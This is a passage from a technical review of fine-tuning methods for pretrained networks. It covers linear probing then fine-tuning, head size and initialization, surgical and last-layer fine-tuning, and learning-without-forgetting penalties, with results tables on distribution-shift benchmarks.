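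Later theory has the same gap. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) considers clients who train a shared network without pooling their data and then each adapt it to their own. It proves that LP-FT gives a loss across all clients no higher than FT does. But the proof again starts from a perfect extractor, and the weights again do not change after the first stage.

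### Results on the ten shifts

For imperfect features, the evidence is therefore experimental. Kumar and colleagues tested LP-FT on the same ten shifts as FT and LP, again choosing its settings by ID validation accuracy. The table gives LP-FT's accuracy and its lead over the other methods in percentage points. The ImageNet row is derived from their overall average.

| Shift | ID accuracy | ID lead over FT | OOD accuracy | OOD lead over FT | OOD lead over LP |
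|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 97.5 | +0.2 | 90.7 | +8.3 | +5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.5 | +0.2 | 93.5 | +1.2 | +10.8 |
| Entity-30 | 93.7 | +0.1 | 62.3 | +1.6 | −0.9 |
| Living-17 | 97.8 | +0.7 | 82.6 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| DomainNet | 91.6 | +7.1 | 80.7 | +25.2 | +1.0 |
| Satellite images | 51.8 | −4.7 | 36.8 | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet, mean of four test sets | 81.7 | 0.0 | 60.6 | +12.5 | +2.5 |
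| Average (six ID datasets, ten OOD) | 85.7 | +0.6 | 68.9 | +9.6 | +2.7 |

LP-FT has the best average ID and OOD accuracy. Its OOD lead over FT is large, but its lead over LP is small on most shifts, and much of the average lead over LP comes from CIFAR-10.1, where LP did badly. On four of the shifts, LP-FT and LP are within a point of each other in OOD accuracy, and LP-FT's ID accuracy is 1 to 3 points higher. The paper claims that LP-FT matches or beats both methods on all ten shifts, but for Entity-30 this is true only within the margin of error.

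LP-FT's average ID lead over FT comes entirely from DomainNet, where FT did unusually badly. LP-FT clearly lost to FT only on the satellite images, where the pretrained features may be weak, though it still beat LP on ID data there.

Part of the trade-off also remained when they repeated the Living-17 experiment with two CLIP networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. LP-FT had the best ID accuracy with both, but under shift it was less accurate than LP, with 77.0% against 78.6% for the ResNet-50 and 86.1% against 87.6% for the vision transformer. It closed 86% of the gap between FT and LP with the ResNet-50 and 75% with the vision transformer.

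Better ID accuracy does not explain LP-FT's improvement over FT. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 at points in training when both had 97.2% ID accuracy, and LP-FT had 90.2% accuracy on STL while FT had 81.8%.

The features moved far less under LP-FT than under FT, as the theory predicts. On Living-17 they moved an average of 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images, about a twentieth of the distance under FT. The reduction was about 30-fold on CIFAR-10 but only about 9-fold on the satellite images. The lower learning rates may explain part of the reduction, since they reduce movement whatever the starting head.

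### Why the size of the head matters

The linear theory attributes the small movement to a head that is already nearly right. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) find a second cause, which is that probed heads are large. They use the neural tangent kernel, a first-order approximation that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights near the starting point. Under this approximation, one step of training on examples xᵢ changes the features of an input x by

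η · Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting head, and δᵢ is the correct label minus the predicted probabilities. The kernel Θ measures how strongly training on xᵢ moves the features of x. These feature changes in turn alter the class scores by

η · Σᵢ V₀ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

Probing shrinks the errors δᵢ, because the network already predicts most training labels well. It also enlarges the head V₀, which appears once in the first formula and twice in the second. If the head is ten times as large, the same errors move the features ten times as far but change the scores a hundred times as much. The features therefore move only a tenth as far for a given change in the scores.

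Probing makes the head grow because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, and only the head can change to increase that confidence. Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify the sentiment of 3,000 Amazon reviews. Probing raised the norm of the head, a measure of its overall size, from 0.95 to about 120, while FT left it at 0.95. The features of the test reviews moved by 2.3 under LP-FT and 19.4 under FT.

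To test the role of size, they multiplied the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100. Larger heads led to smaller feature changes in almost every case, even when the head was random. The main exception was a dataset with only 225 training examples. Scaling the head works for classification because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest. In the regression example, by contrast, a head that started at 3 gave a wrong prediction of 2.91.

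The accuracy gains were much smaller than the reduction in feature movement. On three other text datasets, LP-FT averaged 57.1%, FT 56.4% and LP 49.9%. The difference between LP-FT and FT is within the variation between runs. LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank corrections to them, averaged 58.3% although it moved the features several times as far as LP-FT. Small feature movement is therefore a poor predictor of OOD accuracy on this task. FT also beat LP on every test set, so there was no trade-off for LP-FT to remove.

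A large head can also make the network overconfident. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy (its calibration error) was 18.9 points for LP-FT and 13.6 for FT. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number chosen on validation data, reduced the gaps to 2.4 and 1.8 without changing any predicted class.

### Training the head for less time

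If the pretrained features need improvement, moving them only slightly is a drawback. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, study what happens when the first stage stops early. They call the average size of δᵢ at the start of fine-tuning the "energy" available for changing the features. They prove that, under some approximations, the features move on average by at most a constant times this energy, which is zero when the head fits the training labels perfectly.

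They recommend training the head until it converges if the features are nearly ideal. If the features are good but could be better, stopping earlier leaves room for fine-tuning to improve them. If they are far from what the task needs, a random or barely trained head allows the largest changes. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and transferred to STL, an intermediate amount of head training gave the best validation accuracy after fine-tuning.

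Ren and colleagues also took seven networks that had started from the same pretrained weights but had different amounts of probing before fine-tuning, and paired every feature extractor with every head without further training. Extractors from networks with little or no probing worked badly with the other networks' heads. With longer probing, the extractors and heads became nearly interchangeable, which suggests that the features had kept a common structure. This is more direct evidence of preserved features than Euclidean distance, though it comes from a small network trained on handwritten digits.

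Their account fits the satellite result, where FT moved the features much more than LP-FT and had higher ID accuracy. But they chose the amount of probing by validation accuracy on the new task. The amount that gives the best ID accuracy may not be the best under shift, where extra feature movement is more likely to do harm.

### Calibration, corruptions and anomalies

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested whether LP-FT also makes networks more reliable in other ways. They repeated three of Kumar and colleagues' settings with the same kinds of pretrained network and averaged the results of three runs. In the table, corrupted accuracy is the mean over 15 types of corruption. Anomaly detection measures how well the network's outputs separate normal images from irrelevant ones, such as textures and random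 noise. A score of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

| Task | Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | ID calibration error | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LP | 91.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 62.1 |
| | FT | 95.4 | 87.5 | 74.3 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| | LP-FT | 94.4 | 86.8 | 69.2 | 4.8 | 65.1 |
| DomainNet | LP | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.2 | 3.6 | 86.8 |
| | FT | 76.1 | 45.2 | 51.9 | 16.3 | 88.4 |
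| | LP-FT | 89.9 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 4.3 | 90.2 |
| Living-17 | LP | 95.2 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 6.9 | 99.1 |
| | FT | 95.2 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 11.3 | 97.9 |
| | LP-FT | 96.4 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 2.2 | 99.2 |

LP-FT did well on Living-17 and DomainNet, where it left the features close to the pretrained ones. On CIFAR-10, FT was better on every measure in the table. The gap was especially large in anomaly detection, where FT separated the irrelevant images perfectly and LP-FT did little better than chance. No method protected the CIFAR-10 networks from adversarial perturbations, even those bounded by 2/255, against which FT did best with 2.3% accuracy.

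Trivedi and colleagues found no advantage for LP-FT on CIFAR-10, which conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where LP-FT averaged 92.1% on STL and CIFAR-10.1 and FT averaged 87.4%. The method may be sensitive to its settings. On DomainNet and Living-17, Trivedi and colleagues got acceptable results only when they used very small learning rates and froze the batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's activations.

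On Living-17, LP-FT had the lowest calibration error on ID images, at 2.2 points, but the highest on the shifted images of unfamiliar animals, at 12.6 points compared with about 7 for FT. An oversized head could explain the high error on the shifted images. A temperature chosen on ID validation data might not correct it, because the network's confidence already matches its accuracy on ID data.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that feature distortion is only part of the problem, and that another part is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest pattern that fits the training data. To measure this bias, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label, but in training the digit matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. At test time they used photographs from STL and paired them with digits at random.

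With a 95% match in training, accuracy on the random pairs was 84.2% for LP-FT, 79.1% for LP and 60.2% for FT. With a 100% match, the training data contained no evidence that the photograph mattered more than the digit, and accuracy was 75.5% for LP-FT, 77.0% for LP and 27.0% for FT. LP-FT therefore avoids most of FT's reliance on the digits, but its second stage can add a little when the match is 100%.

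The three proposed fixes change only how the head is trained before fine-tuning, so they add little computation. The first, virtual adversarial training, finds the small change to an image's features that most alters the head's predictions, and penalises the head according to how much its predictions change. The second trains the head on features altered to make its predictions as uncertain as possible. The third trains several sparse heads together and averages their weights. With the 100% match, averaging the heads raised accuracy on random pairs from 75.5% to 82.4%, and the other two fixes raised it by 0 to 3 points.

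On CIFAR-10, virtual adversarial training raised LP-FT's OOD accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0% and its corrupted accuracy from 69.2% to 74.4%, about level with FT. It also increased the ID calibration error from 4.8 to 7.1 points. Training on uncertain features did more for anomaly detection, which rose from 65.1% to 95.6%. The features moved about as far from the pretrained ones as under ordinary LP-FT, so the improvements must have come from better heads. On DomainNet and Living-17, all three fixes left OOD accuracy within a point of ordinary LP-FT.

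### Starting from a zero-shot head

If a network has a text encoder, as CLIP does, fine-tuning can start from the zero-shot head, with no probing. Kumar and colleagues suggest this as a counterpart to LP-FT and note that Wortsman and colleagues did it in concurrent work in 2021. In the theory, the head alignment error φ is then small from the start if the class names describe the classes well.

Unlike a probed head, the zero-shot head isn't trained on the new images, so it can't have learned misleading patterns from them, such as the digits in Trivedi and colleagues' test. But it usually fits the training labels less well, so its errors are larger and, by the kernel formula, change the features more during fine-tuning.

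The head's starting weights matter most when labels are scarce. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) compares zero-shot and random starting weights for classifiers of tissue slides. The zero-shot weights beat the best random ones by 19.6% with four training examples per class and by 5.2% with sixteen. With one common random initialization, the classifier scored 60.8 after training on four examples per class and 70.3 after sixteen. A zero-shot classifier with no training scored 83.0.

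The reason is similar to the argument about features outside the training span. A few examples cover only a few directions of the feature space, and gradient descent leaves the head's weights in all other directions at their starting values. If those values are random, they add noise to predictions on new slides. However, the experiment covers only the classifier on top of the extractor, so it doesn't test fine-tuning the whole network from a zero-shot head.

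Networks without a text encoder can use a similar shortcut. *Meta-Learning Hyperparameters for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets each class's starting weights to the average of its training images' frozen features, which takes one pass through the data.

### Tests with few labels

Xu and colleagues tested LP-FT in 2026 as part of their work on active fine-tuning. They used a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and labelled between 5% and 30% of the training images in a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. With 5% labelled, LP-FT reached 63.4% accuracy, LP 59.9% and FT 46.7%. With 30% labelled, LP-FT reached 81.8%, LP 77.1% and FT 80.0%, so LP-FT's lead over FT shrank from 16.7 points to 1.8. These accuracies are on ordinary test images, so they don't show whether LP-FT would keep its lead under distribution shift.

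Xu and colleagues then added a third stage, which freezes the fine-tuned extractor and trains a new, lightweight classifier on altered copies of its features. Accuracy at 5% rose from 63.4% to 70.6%. Evidently, the head trained alongside the extractor was not making the best use of the final features, even with a good initialization.

LP-FT has given weaker results with some web-scale models and in Pogoncheff and Beyeler's experiments with small source networks trained for corruption robustness. It can also do worse than FT on ordinary images if the new task needs features the network didn't learn in pretraining. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 specific car models as classes, Xu and colleagues found that with 30% of the labels, LP reached only 23.6%, while LP-FT reached 48.9% and FT 51.9%.

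## When is full fine-tuning the more robust choice?

Linear probing freezes the pretrained features, including their flaws. Full fine-tuning can therefore be more robust when the distribution shift is small, when the pretrained features suit the task poorly, or when they encode something that changes under the shift, such as which scanner produced an image.

### Small shifts and poor features

The earlier network, with extractor (1, 1, 1) and true weights (2, 2.2, 2), was trained on the first two inputs only. FT fits both training inputs exactly but is far off in the unseen third direction, while LP is off by 0.1 in every direction. Most real test inputs mix familiar and unfamiliar directions. On (0, 1, 0.1), the correct answer is 2.40, FT predicts 2.35 and LP predicts 2.31. FT is more accurate until the third number reaches about 0.16. This would be consistent with FT outperforming LP on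 CIFAR-10.1.

The first worked example shows the effect of poor features if the extractor is changed from (1, 1) to (1, 2), which gives the second number twice the weight it should have. The true weights are still (2, 2), and the only training input is (1, 0), with the answer 2. LP sets the head to 2 and predicts 2 × 2 = 4 on the unseen input (0, 1), where the truth is 2. FT from a zero head again ends at b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25, and predicts 1.25 × 2 ≈ 2.50. LP-FT also predicts 4, because probing leaves no training error for fine-tuning to reduce.

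FT has learned nothing about the second number here. Its head happens to be too small, which offsets a feature that is too large. Kumar and colleagues could not rule out this kind of cancellation in their lower bound. If the extractor were (1, 0.5), FT would predict 0.62 and LP 1.00, so LP would be closer. FT is closer in this example when b₂ is above about 1.23 or below zero. The linear model shows that LP's advantage isn't guaranteed when features are poor, but it gives no strong reason to expect FT to win.

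In deep networks, a better reason to favor FT is that it can improve weak features on the training images, and the improvement may carry over to related images. Kumar and colleagues tested this on Living-17 with MoCo-v1, an older pretrained network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse than that of the MoCo-v2 network in their main experiments. FT got 96% on ID data and 71% on OOD data, against 92% and 66% for LP. With MoCo-v2, LP had the higher OOD accuracy, 82% against 78% for FT. Using the weaker features lowered OOD accuracy by 16 points for LP but only 7 for FT.

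One dataset and two pretrained networks are too few to show how good the features need to be. Kumar and colleagues derive a threshold on the feature error ε below which LP is more robust, assuming normally distributed training inputs, but nobody knows ε for a real task.

### What pretraining can't fix

Preserving pretrained features is only useful if they help with the shift in question. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, they can help with unfamiliar kinds of input but not with bias in the training data. In the logistic regression theorem behind this rule, gradient descent from starting weights w_init ends at

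ŵ = w_ref + proj(w_init)

Here w_ref depends only on the training data. The term proj(w_init) is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to every training input, and it is the only term that depends on pretraining.

To test the idea on image networks, they made four altered versions of ImageNet. The first two had nothing new in the test images. In one, a colour tint that matched the label in training no longer did, and in the other, the classes appeared in different proportions. The third version had test images with unfamiliar tints, and the fourth had them upside down. They adapted two pretrained vision transformers by FT, by LP-FT and by FT from a zero-shot head, and compared them with the same architecture trained from scratch. Effective robustness was close to zero on the first two versions but substantial on the last two. Making the bias stronger or weaker didn't change this.

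They also trained a classifier to tell natural test sets apart from ImageNet and used it to divide those test sets. On both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, their 55 pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that looked unlike ImageNet than on those that resembled it.

This suggests keeping pretrained structure for the kinds of input that the training data lacks. Where the training data is plentiful but biased, keeping that structure offers much less protection, so FT can fit the task more closely with little loss of robustness. This is an inference, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare pretraining with training from scratch, not LP with FT. The distinction between missing and biased data is also less clear when counterexamples to a bias are rare. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work on language models which argues that pretraining can help in that case, because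 pretrained networks generalise better from a few counterexamples.

When the training data are biased, changing the data can improve robustness more than trying to preserve what the pretrained network learned. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier of hair colour can rely on gender. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave very little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a set of 64 images, all of women, pairing each real photograph with an edited copy that had the other hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on this set gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy, and they extrapolated less well from women to men.

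### Features that encode the nuisance

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and networks pretrained on tissue images learn those differences. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten such networks to make them less sensitive to scanner and stain. Their main measure is a robustness index, which is high when the images closest together in feature space share a tissue type rather than a hospital. The index rose for all ten networks, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average.

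Fine-tuning greatly changed the features of a network called Phikon-v2. Filiot and colleagues grouped the features into clusters and compared the clusters with the known labels, using a score where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Before fine-tuning, the clusters partly matched the hospital labels (0.46) but matched the cancer labels no better than chance (0.00). Afterwards, they mostly matched the cancer labels (0.67), and agreement with the hospital labels fell to near chance (0.01). The images came from five Dutch hospitals absent from the fine-tuning data, so the network had not simply memorised those hospitals' scanners.

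Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting the output features, without changing the extractor, can remove only part of the shift. Subtraction would be enough if each scanner merely added a constant to the features, and plots of another network's features suggested that it does. The researchers used each layer's features to find the same piece of tissue in images from other scanners. Fine-tuning raised the retrieval score at the final layer from 0.91 to 0.99, and the fine-tuned network reached any given score about eight layers earlier. This evidence is indirect, because they report no test of such a correction.

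Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't measure accuracy under shift. On ordinary benchmarks with frozen features, the gains were small. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average accuracy of linear probes on small image tiles rose from 83.2% to 83.3%. Still, removing so much hospital information did no general harm. The researchers, who work at the company Waiv, describe their method as label-free but don't disclose the recipe, so others can't yet tell which part of it matters.

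*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for anatomix, a network whose features were already stable. It had learned from synthetic 3D scans to give similar features across scanners and imaging methods. The task was to outline organs, vessels or tumours in scans unlike the training ones. The table gives Dice scores, which measure overlap with the correct outline on a scale where 100 is perfect.

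| Task and shift | Ordinary training on scans | FT of anatomix | Frozen anatomix features plus scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI sequence | 38.9 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| Brain arteries, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Heart, milder to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| Abdominal MRI, new imaging phase | 25.3 | 23.7 | 46.0 |
| Prostate MRI, new sites | 83.0 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

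Fine-tuning scored below the frozen features on all six tasks, though the heart and prostate differences are within the margin of error. On the other four tasks, it also scored below ordinary training, so it lost all the benefit of starting from anatomix.

The last column reports a more elaborate method than linear probing. Diaz and colleagues trained a full segmentation network on the frozen features together with the raw scan, and hid random channels during training so that the network couldn't rely on the scan alone. These additions account for some of the lead. On the brain arteries, however, a network given only the frozen features came within half a point of the full method on validation data, so most of the 30-point gap there must come from keeping the features frozen.

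The two studies differ in their starting features and their training objectives. Phikon-v2's features encoded which hospital an image came from, so FT had a lot to correct, whereas anatomix's features were already stable and FT could make them less so. Diaz and colleagues fine-tuned anatomix to minimise segmentation error on the training scans, which rewards any cue that works on them, including brightness patterns specific to CT. Filiot and colleagues trained without task labels and directly targeted insensitivity to scanner and stain.

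An objective of that kind presumably needs training images from different scanners or with different stains, since images from one scanner don't show what will change on another. But variety alone isn't enough. The brain tumour training data included three MRI sequences, and FT still scored 8.5 points below the frozen features on a fourth.

### Updating only some of the layers

Often only one part of a network is poorly suited to the new data. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) updated a single block of layers and froze the rest, sometimes including the head. Their setting is easier than the usual OOD test because they had a small labelled sample from the shifted distribution, such as 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy on other images from that distribution.

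| Shift | No adaptation | All layers | Best single block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | first |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | first |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | middle |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | middle |
| CIFAR-10, labels reassigned | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | last layer |
| Waterbirds, background no longer matches | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | last layer |
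| CelebA, gender no longer matches | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | last layer |

The best block to fine-tune depends on what the shift changes. Corruption changes the pixels, so the early layers need to change. Reassigned labels leave the features valid, so only the head needs to change. The gains from tuning the best block instead of the full network range from 0.4 points on Living-17, which is within the margin of error, to 7.9 points on the reassigned labels.

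A variant of the toy network shows why updating more parameters can be worse. The pretrained network has extractor (1, 1) and head 2, which is correct everywhere until a faulty sensor halves the first number. The new training input is (0.5, 0), and the answer is still 2. Updating only the extractor doubles b₁ to 2 and leaves the correct prediction of 2 on (0, 1) unchanged. Updating only the head raises v to 4, which changes the prediction on (0, 1) to 4. Full FT ends at b₁ ≈ 1.66 and v ≈ 2.40, and predicts 2.40 on (0, 1). Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, for some shifts and small samples, updating the first layer reaches zero error, while full FT has a higher error at every moment of training.

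Results with CLIP on tumour images from a new hospital are consistent with the pathology study. Updating only the earliest layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning and 90.1% for updating only the head. On satellite images, updating the last three attention blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning.

Choosing the block takes one training run per block and held-out labels from the shifted distribution. Lee and colleagues also tried an automatic version that gives a larger learning rate to weights whose gradients are large relative to their size. In a single run, it matched or beat full FT on all seven shifts, but on most of them it did worse than tuning the best single block. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the advantage over full FT shrank as the labelled sample grew.

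Updating every layer is riskier without labels. Lee and colleagues adapted a network to a stream of corrupted ImageNet images by training it to make more confident predictions. Accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when they updated all layers, but rose to 49.0% when they updated only the first block.

### Retraining only the last layer

When the training data contain misleading correlations, full fine-tuning may produce good features but a bad head. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 had 73.8% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. Even when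 every training bird was on its matching background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its head gave the background too much weight.

Deep feature reweighting fine-tunes the whole network as usual, discards the head, and trains a new one on a small held-out set in which every combination of class and spurious feature is equally common. This reverses the order of LP-FT, which trains the head first. The new head must be trained on balanced data, and reusing the original training images worked less well.

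| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA hair colour | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average falls because it weights the groups by how common they are in training, where the misleading cue helps. The method also depends on the fine-tuned features containing the right information. They mostly did, except when a very simple cue, a handwritten digit, matched the label perfectly in training and the real task, telling cars from trucks, was much harder.

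Later work reduced the need for balanced data but also found limits to retraining only the head. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiu and others that reduces the need for group labels by retraining the head on held-out training images, with more weight on those the network gets wrong. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical images, retraining the head can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

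A new head can't supply features for unfamiliar inputs, so it complements pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined the two on satellite images. They trained on images from 2002 to 2012, tested on images from 2016 and 2017, and scored each model by its performance in its worst region. Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP network and retraining the head on balanced data each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave more. The two changes corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors in each set.

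## What do the learning-without-forgetting and Hints losses compute?

Freezing layers, starting from a better head and training only one block all restrict how the weights can change. Drift penalties let every weight change, but penalize differences between the network's responses to the training images and those of a reference network. These penalties vary in which responses they compare and which reference network they use.

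### Output LwF step by step

Li and Hoiem start from a network that already handles an old task and add a new one, using only the new task's images. Output LwF has four steps:

1. Run each new image through the original network and record its probabilities for the old classes. For a network trained on ImageNet, this gives 1,000 numbers per image.
2. Add a new head with random weights beside the old one.
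3. Warm up by training only the new head until it converges.
4. Train all the weights, including the old head, on the new-task loss plus the penalty.

The recorded probabilities don't have to be correct or even sensible. An ImageNet network has no class for most of the bird species in a new dataset, but its probabilities still describe how it responds to those images.

The loss for one image, leaving out a small weight decay term, is

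L = −log q + λ · L_old

where q is the probability that the new head gives to the correct new class. The penalty is

L_old = −Σᵢ p′ᵢ log p̂′ᵢ

Here p stands for the recorded old-class probabilities and p̂ for the current ones. The prime means that a temperature T has softened them:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Li and Hoiem use T = 2, which means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This gives more weight to the unlikely classes, whose relative probabilities carry information about which classes the network treats as similar. Simpler measures of the difference between outputs did almost as well, so the exact choice of measure matters little.

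L_old is smallest, and its gradient is zero, when the current probabilities equal the recorded ones. The warm-up leaves the old outputs unchanged, so apart from training noise such as dropout, L_old has no effect in step 4 until the new-task loss has changed the network's weights.

### How much output LwF preserved

Most of Li and Hoiem's experiments use AlexNet, an early image network, pretrained on either ImageNet or Places365, a set of 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene classes. The new tasks use four datasets. VOC (common objects), a bird species dataset and an indoor scene dataset each have 5,000 to 6,000 training images, and the fourth dataset is MNIST (handwritten digits). Each table cell gives the old-task score and then the new-task score, averaged over three runs. Scores are accuracies, except that VOC uses mean average precision.

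| Old task → new task | Output LwF | FT after warm-up | Frozen extractor | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → VOC | 56.2 / 76.1 | 55.3 / 75.8 | 57.0 / 75.6 | 56.9 / 75.9 |
| ImageNet → birds | 54.7 / 57.7 | 50.9 / 57.0 | 57.0 / 52.5 | 55.3 / 56.6 |
| ImageNet → indoor scenes | 55.9 / 64.5 | 53.9 / 63.8 | 57.1 / 61.2 | 56.4 / 63.9 |
| Places365 → VOC | 50.6 / 70.2 | 48.4 / 70.3 | 51.7 / 68.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 |
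| Places365 → birds | 47.9 / 34.8 | 43.3 / 35.8 | 51.7 / 22.5 | 50.2 / 36.3 |
| Places365 → indoor scenes | 50.9 / 75.2 | 48.8 / 73.5 | 51.7 / 73.5 | 51.2 / 74.9 |
| ImageNet → digits | 49.8 / 99.3 | 47.0 / 99.3 | 57.1 / 98.5 | 57.0 / 99.3 |

The frozen extractor keeps the original network's old-task accuracy exactly. It is slightly more flexible than linear probing, because Li and Hoiem trained a two-layer network on top of it. Joint training uses both the old and the new images and labels, and Li and Hoiem treat it as a rough upper bound.

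Fine-tuning lowered old-task accuracy by 5.1 points on average and output LwF lowered it by 2.5, so the penalty prevented about half the forgetting. The penalty also raised new-task accuracy above fine-tuning's on four of the seven task pairs, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Li and Hoiem hadn't expected this and attribute it to regularization.

Output LwF failed most clearly after training on handwritten digits, when it lost 7.3 points on ImageNet while joint training lost almost nothing. The original network's responses to digits carry little information about how it handles photographs, so preserving them does little for the old task. Forgetting was also worse with VGG, a larger network. After training on birds, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 60.6% with output LwF, 50.7% with FT and 68.6% with joint training.

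The fine-tuning baseline in the table is really LP-FT, because Li and Hoiem gave it the same warm-up. With the warm-up, ImageNet accuracy after training on birds was 50.9% for FT and 54.7% for output LwF. Without it, accuracy was 42.5% for FT and 53.5% for output LwF, so the penalty's advantage grew from 4 points to 11. A good starting head and a penalty on outputs seem to prevent much of the same damage. However, both methods were 2 to 3 points more accurate on birds without the warm-up.

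Lowering the learning rate did not work as well as the penalty. With the extractor's rate cut to a tenth, FT reached 52.2% on ImageNet and 54.9% on birds, below output LwF on both.

Li and Hoiem also added new classes in three batches, re-recording the old outputs before each batch. Output LwF forgot more slowly than FT, but on the original task it fell behind joint training. Each new recording comes from a network that has already drifted, so errors can build up.

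### From outputs to features

Old-class probabilities constrain the features only partly. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 old classes. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities fix at most 999 directions of the feature space. The features can move in at least 1,049 other directions without changing the penalty. With ten old classes, the penalty fixes at most nine directions. Letting the old head adapt, as Li and Hoiem do, allows the features to move even more.

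Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016), in *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, penalize movement of the features themselves. They consider a network that meets the same classes in a new form, such as handwritten digits followed by photographs of house numbers. They freeze the head, which keeps the boundaries between classes in place, and train the extractor to minimise

λ_c · task loss + λ_e · ½‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖²

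where g₀ is the original extractor and g the current one. Ideally x would be an old image, but the method assumes that the old images are unavailable and uses the new ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the house numbers brought accuracy on them to 87.8%, but accuracy on the handwritten digits fell from 99.3% to 59.9%. With the penalty, the network scored 97.4% on the handwritten digits and 83.8% on the house numbers. A penalty a quarter as strong gave 87.6% on the house numbers and still around 90% on the handwritten digits. For the much smaller change from colour to greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the weaker penalty gave higher accuracy on both versions than ordinary fine-tuning did.

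Li and Hoiem compared this method with output LwF on their seven pairs, adding a new head for the new task. Output LwF was more accurate on the new task in all seven, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, and the old-task results were mixed. Part of the difference comes from the strength of the penalties. When Li and Hoiem varied λ on two of the pairs, output LwF was better on one and about equal on the other.

Feature LwF, the version that Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, drops the old head altogether. They wanted to preserve a network's adversarial robustness, which they had traced to its feature extractor, and had no further use for its old classes. The loss is

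L = task loss + λ · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖

The comparison uses the penultimate layer, whose features feed the new head. The first half of training updates only the new head, and the second half updates all the weights at a lower learning rate. With λ = 0, the procedure is LP-FT.

This formula uses the plain distance, whereas Jung and colleagues square it. A squared distance has almost no gradient near zero, so it barely resists small movements of the features but resists large ones more strongly. The gradient of a plain distance has the same size however far the features have moved, so they tend to stay where they are unless the task loss's gradient with respect to them is larger than λ.

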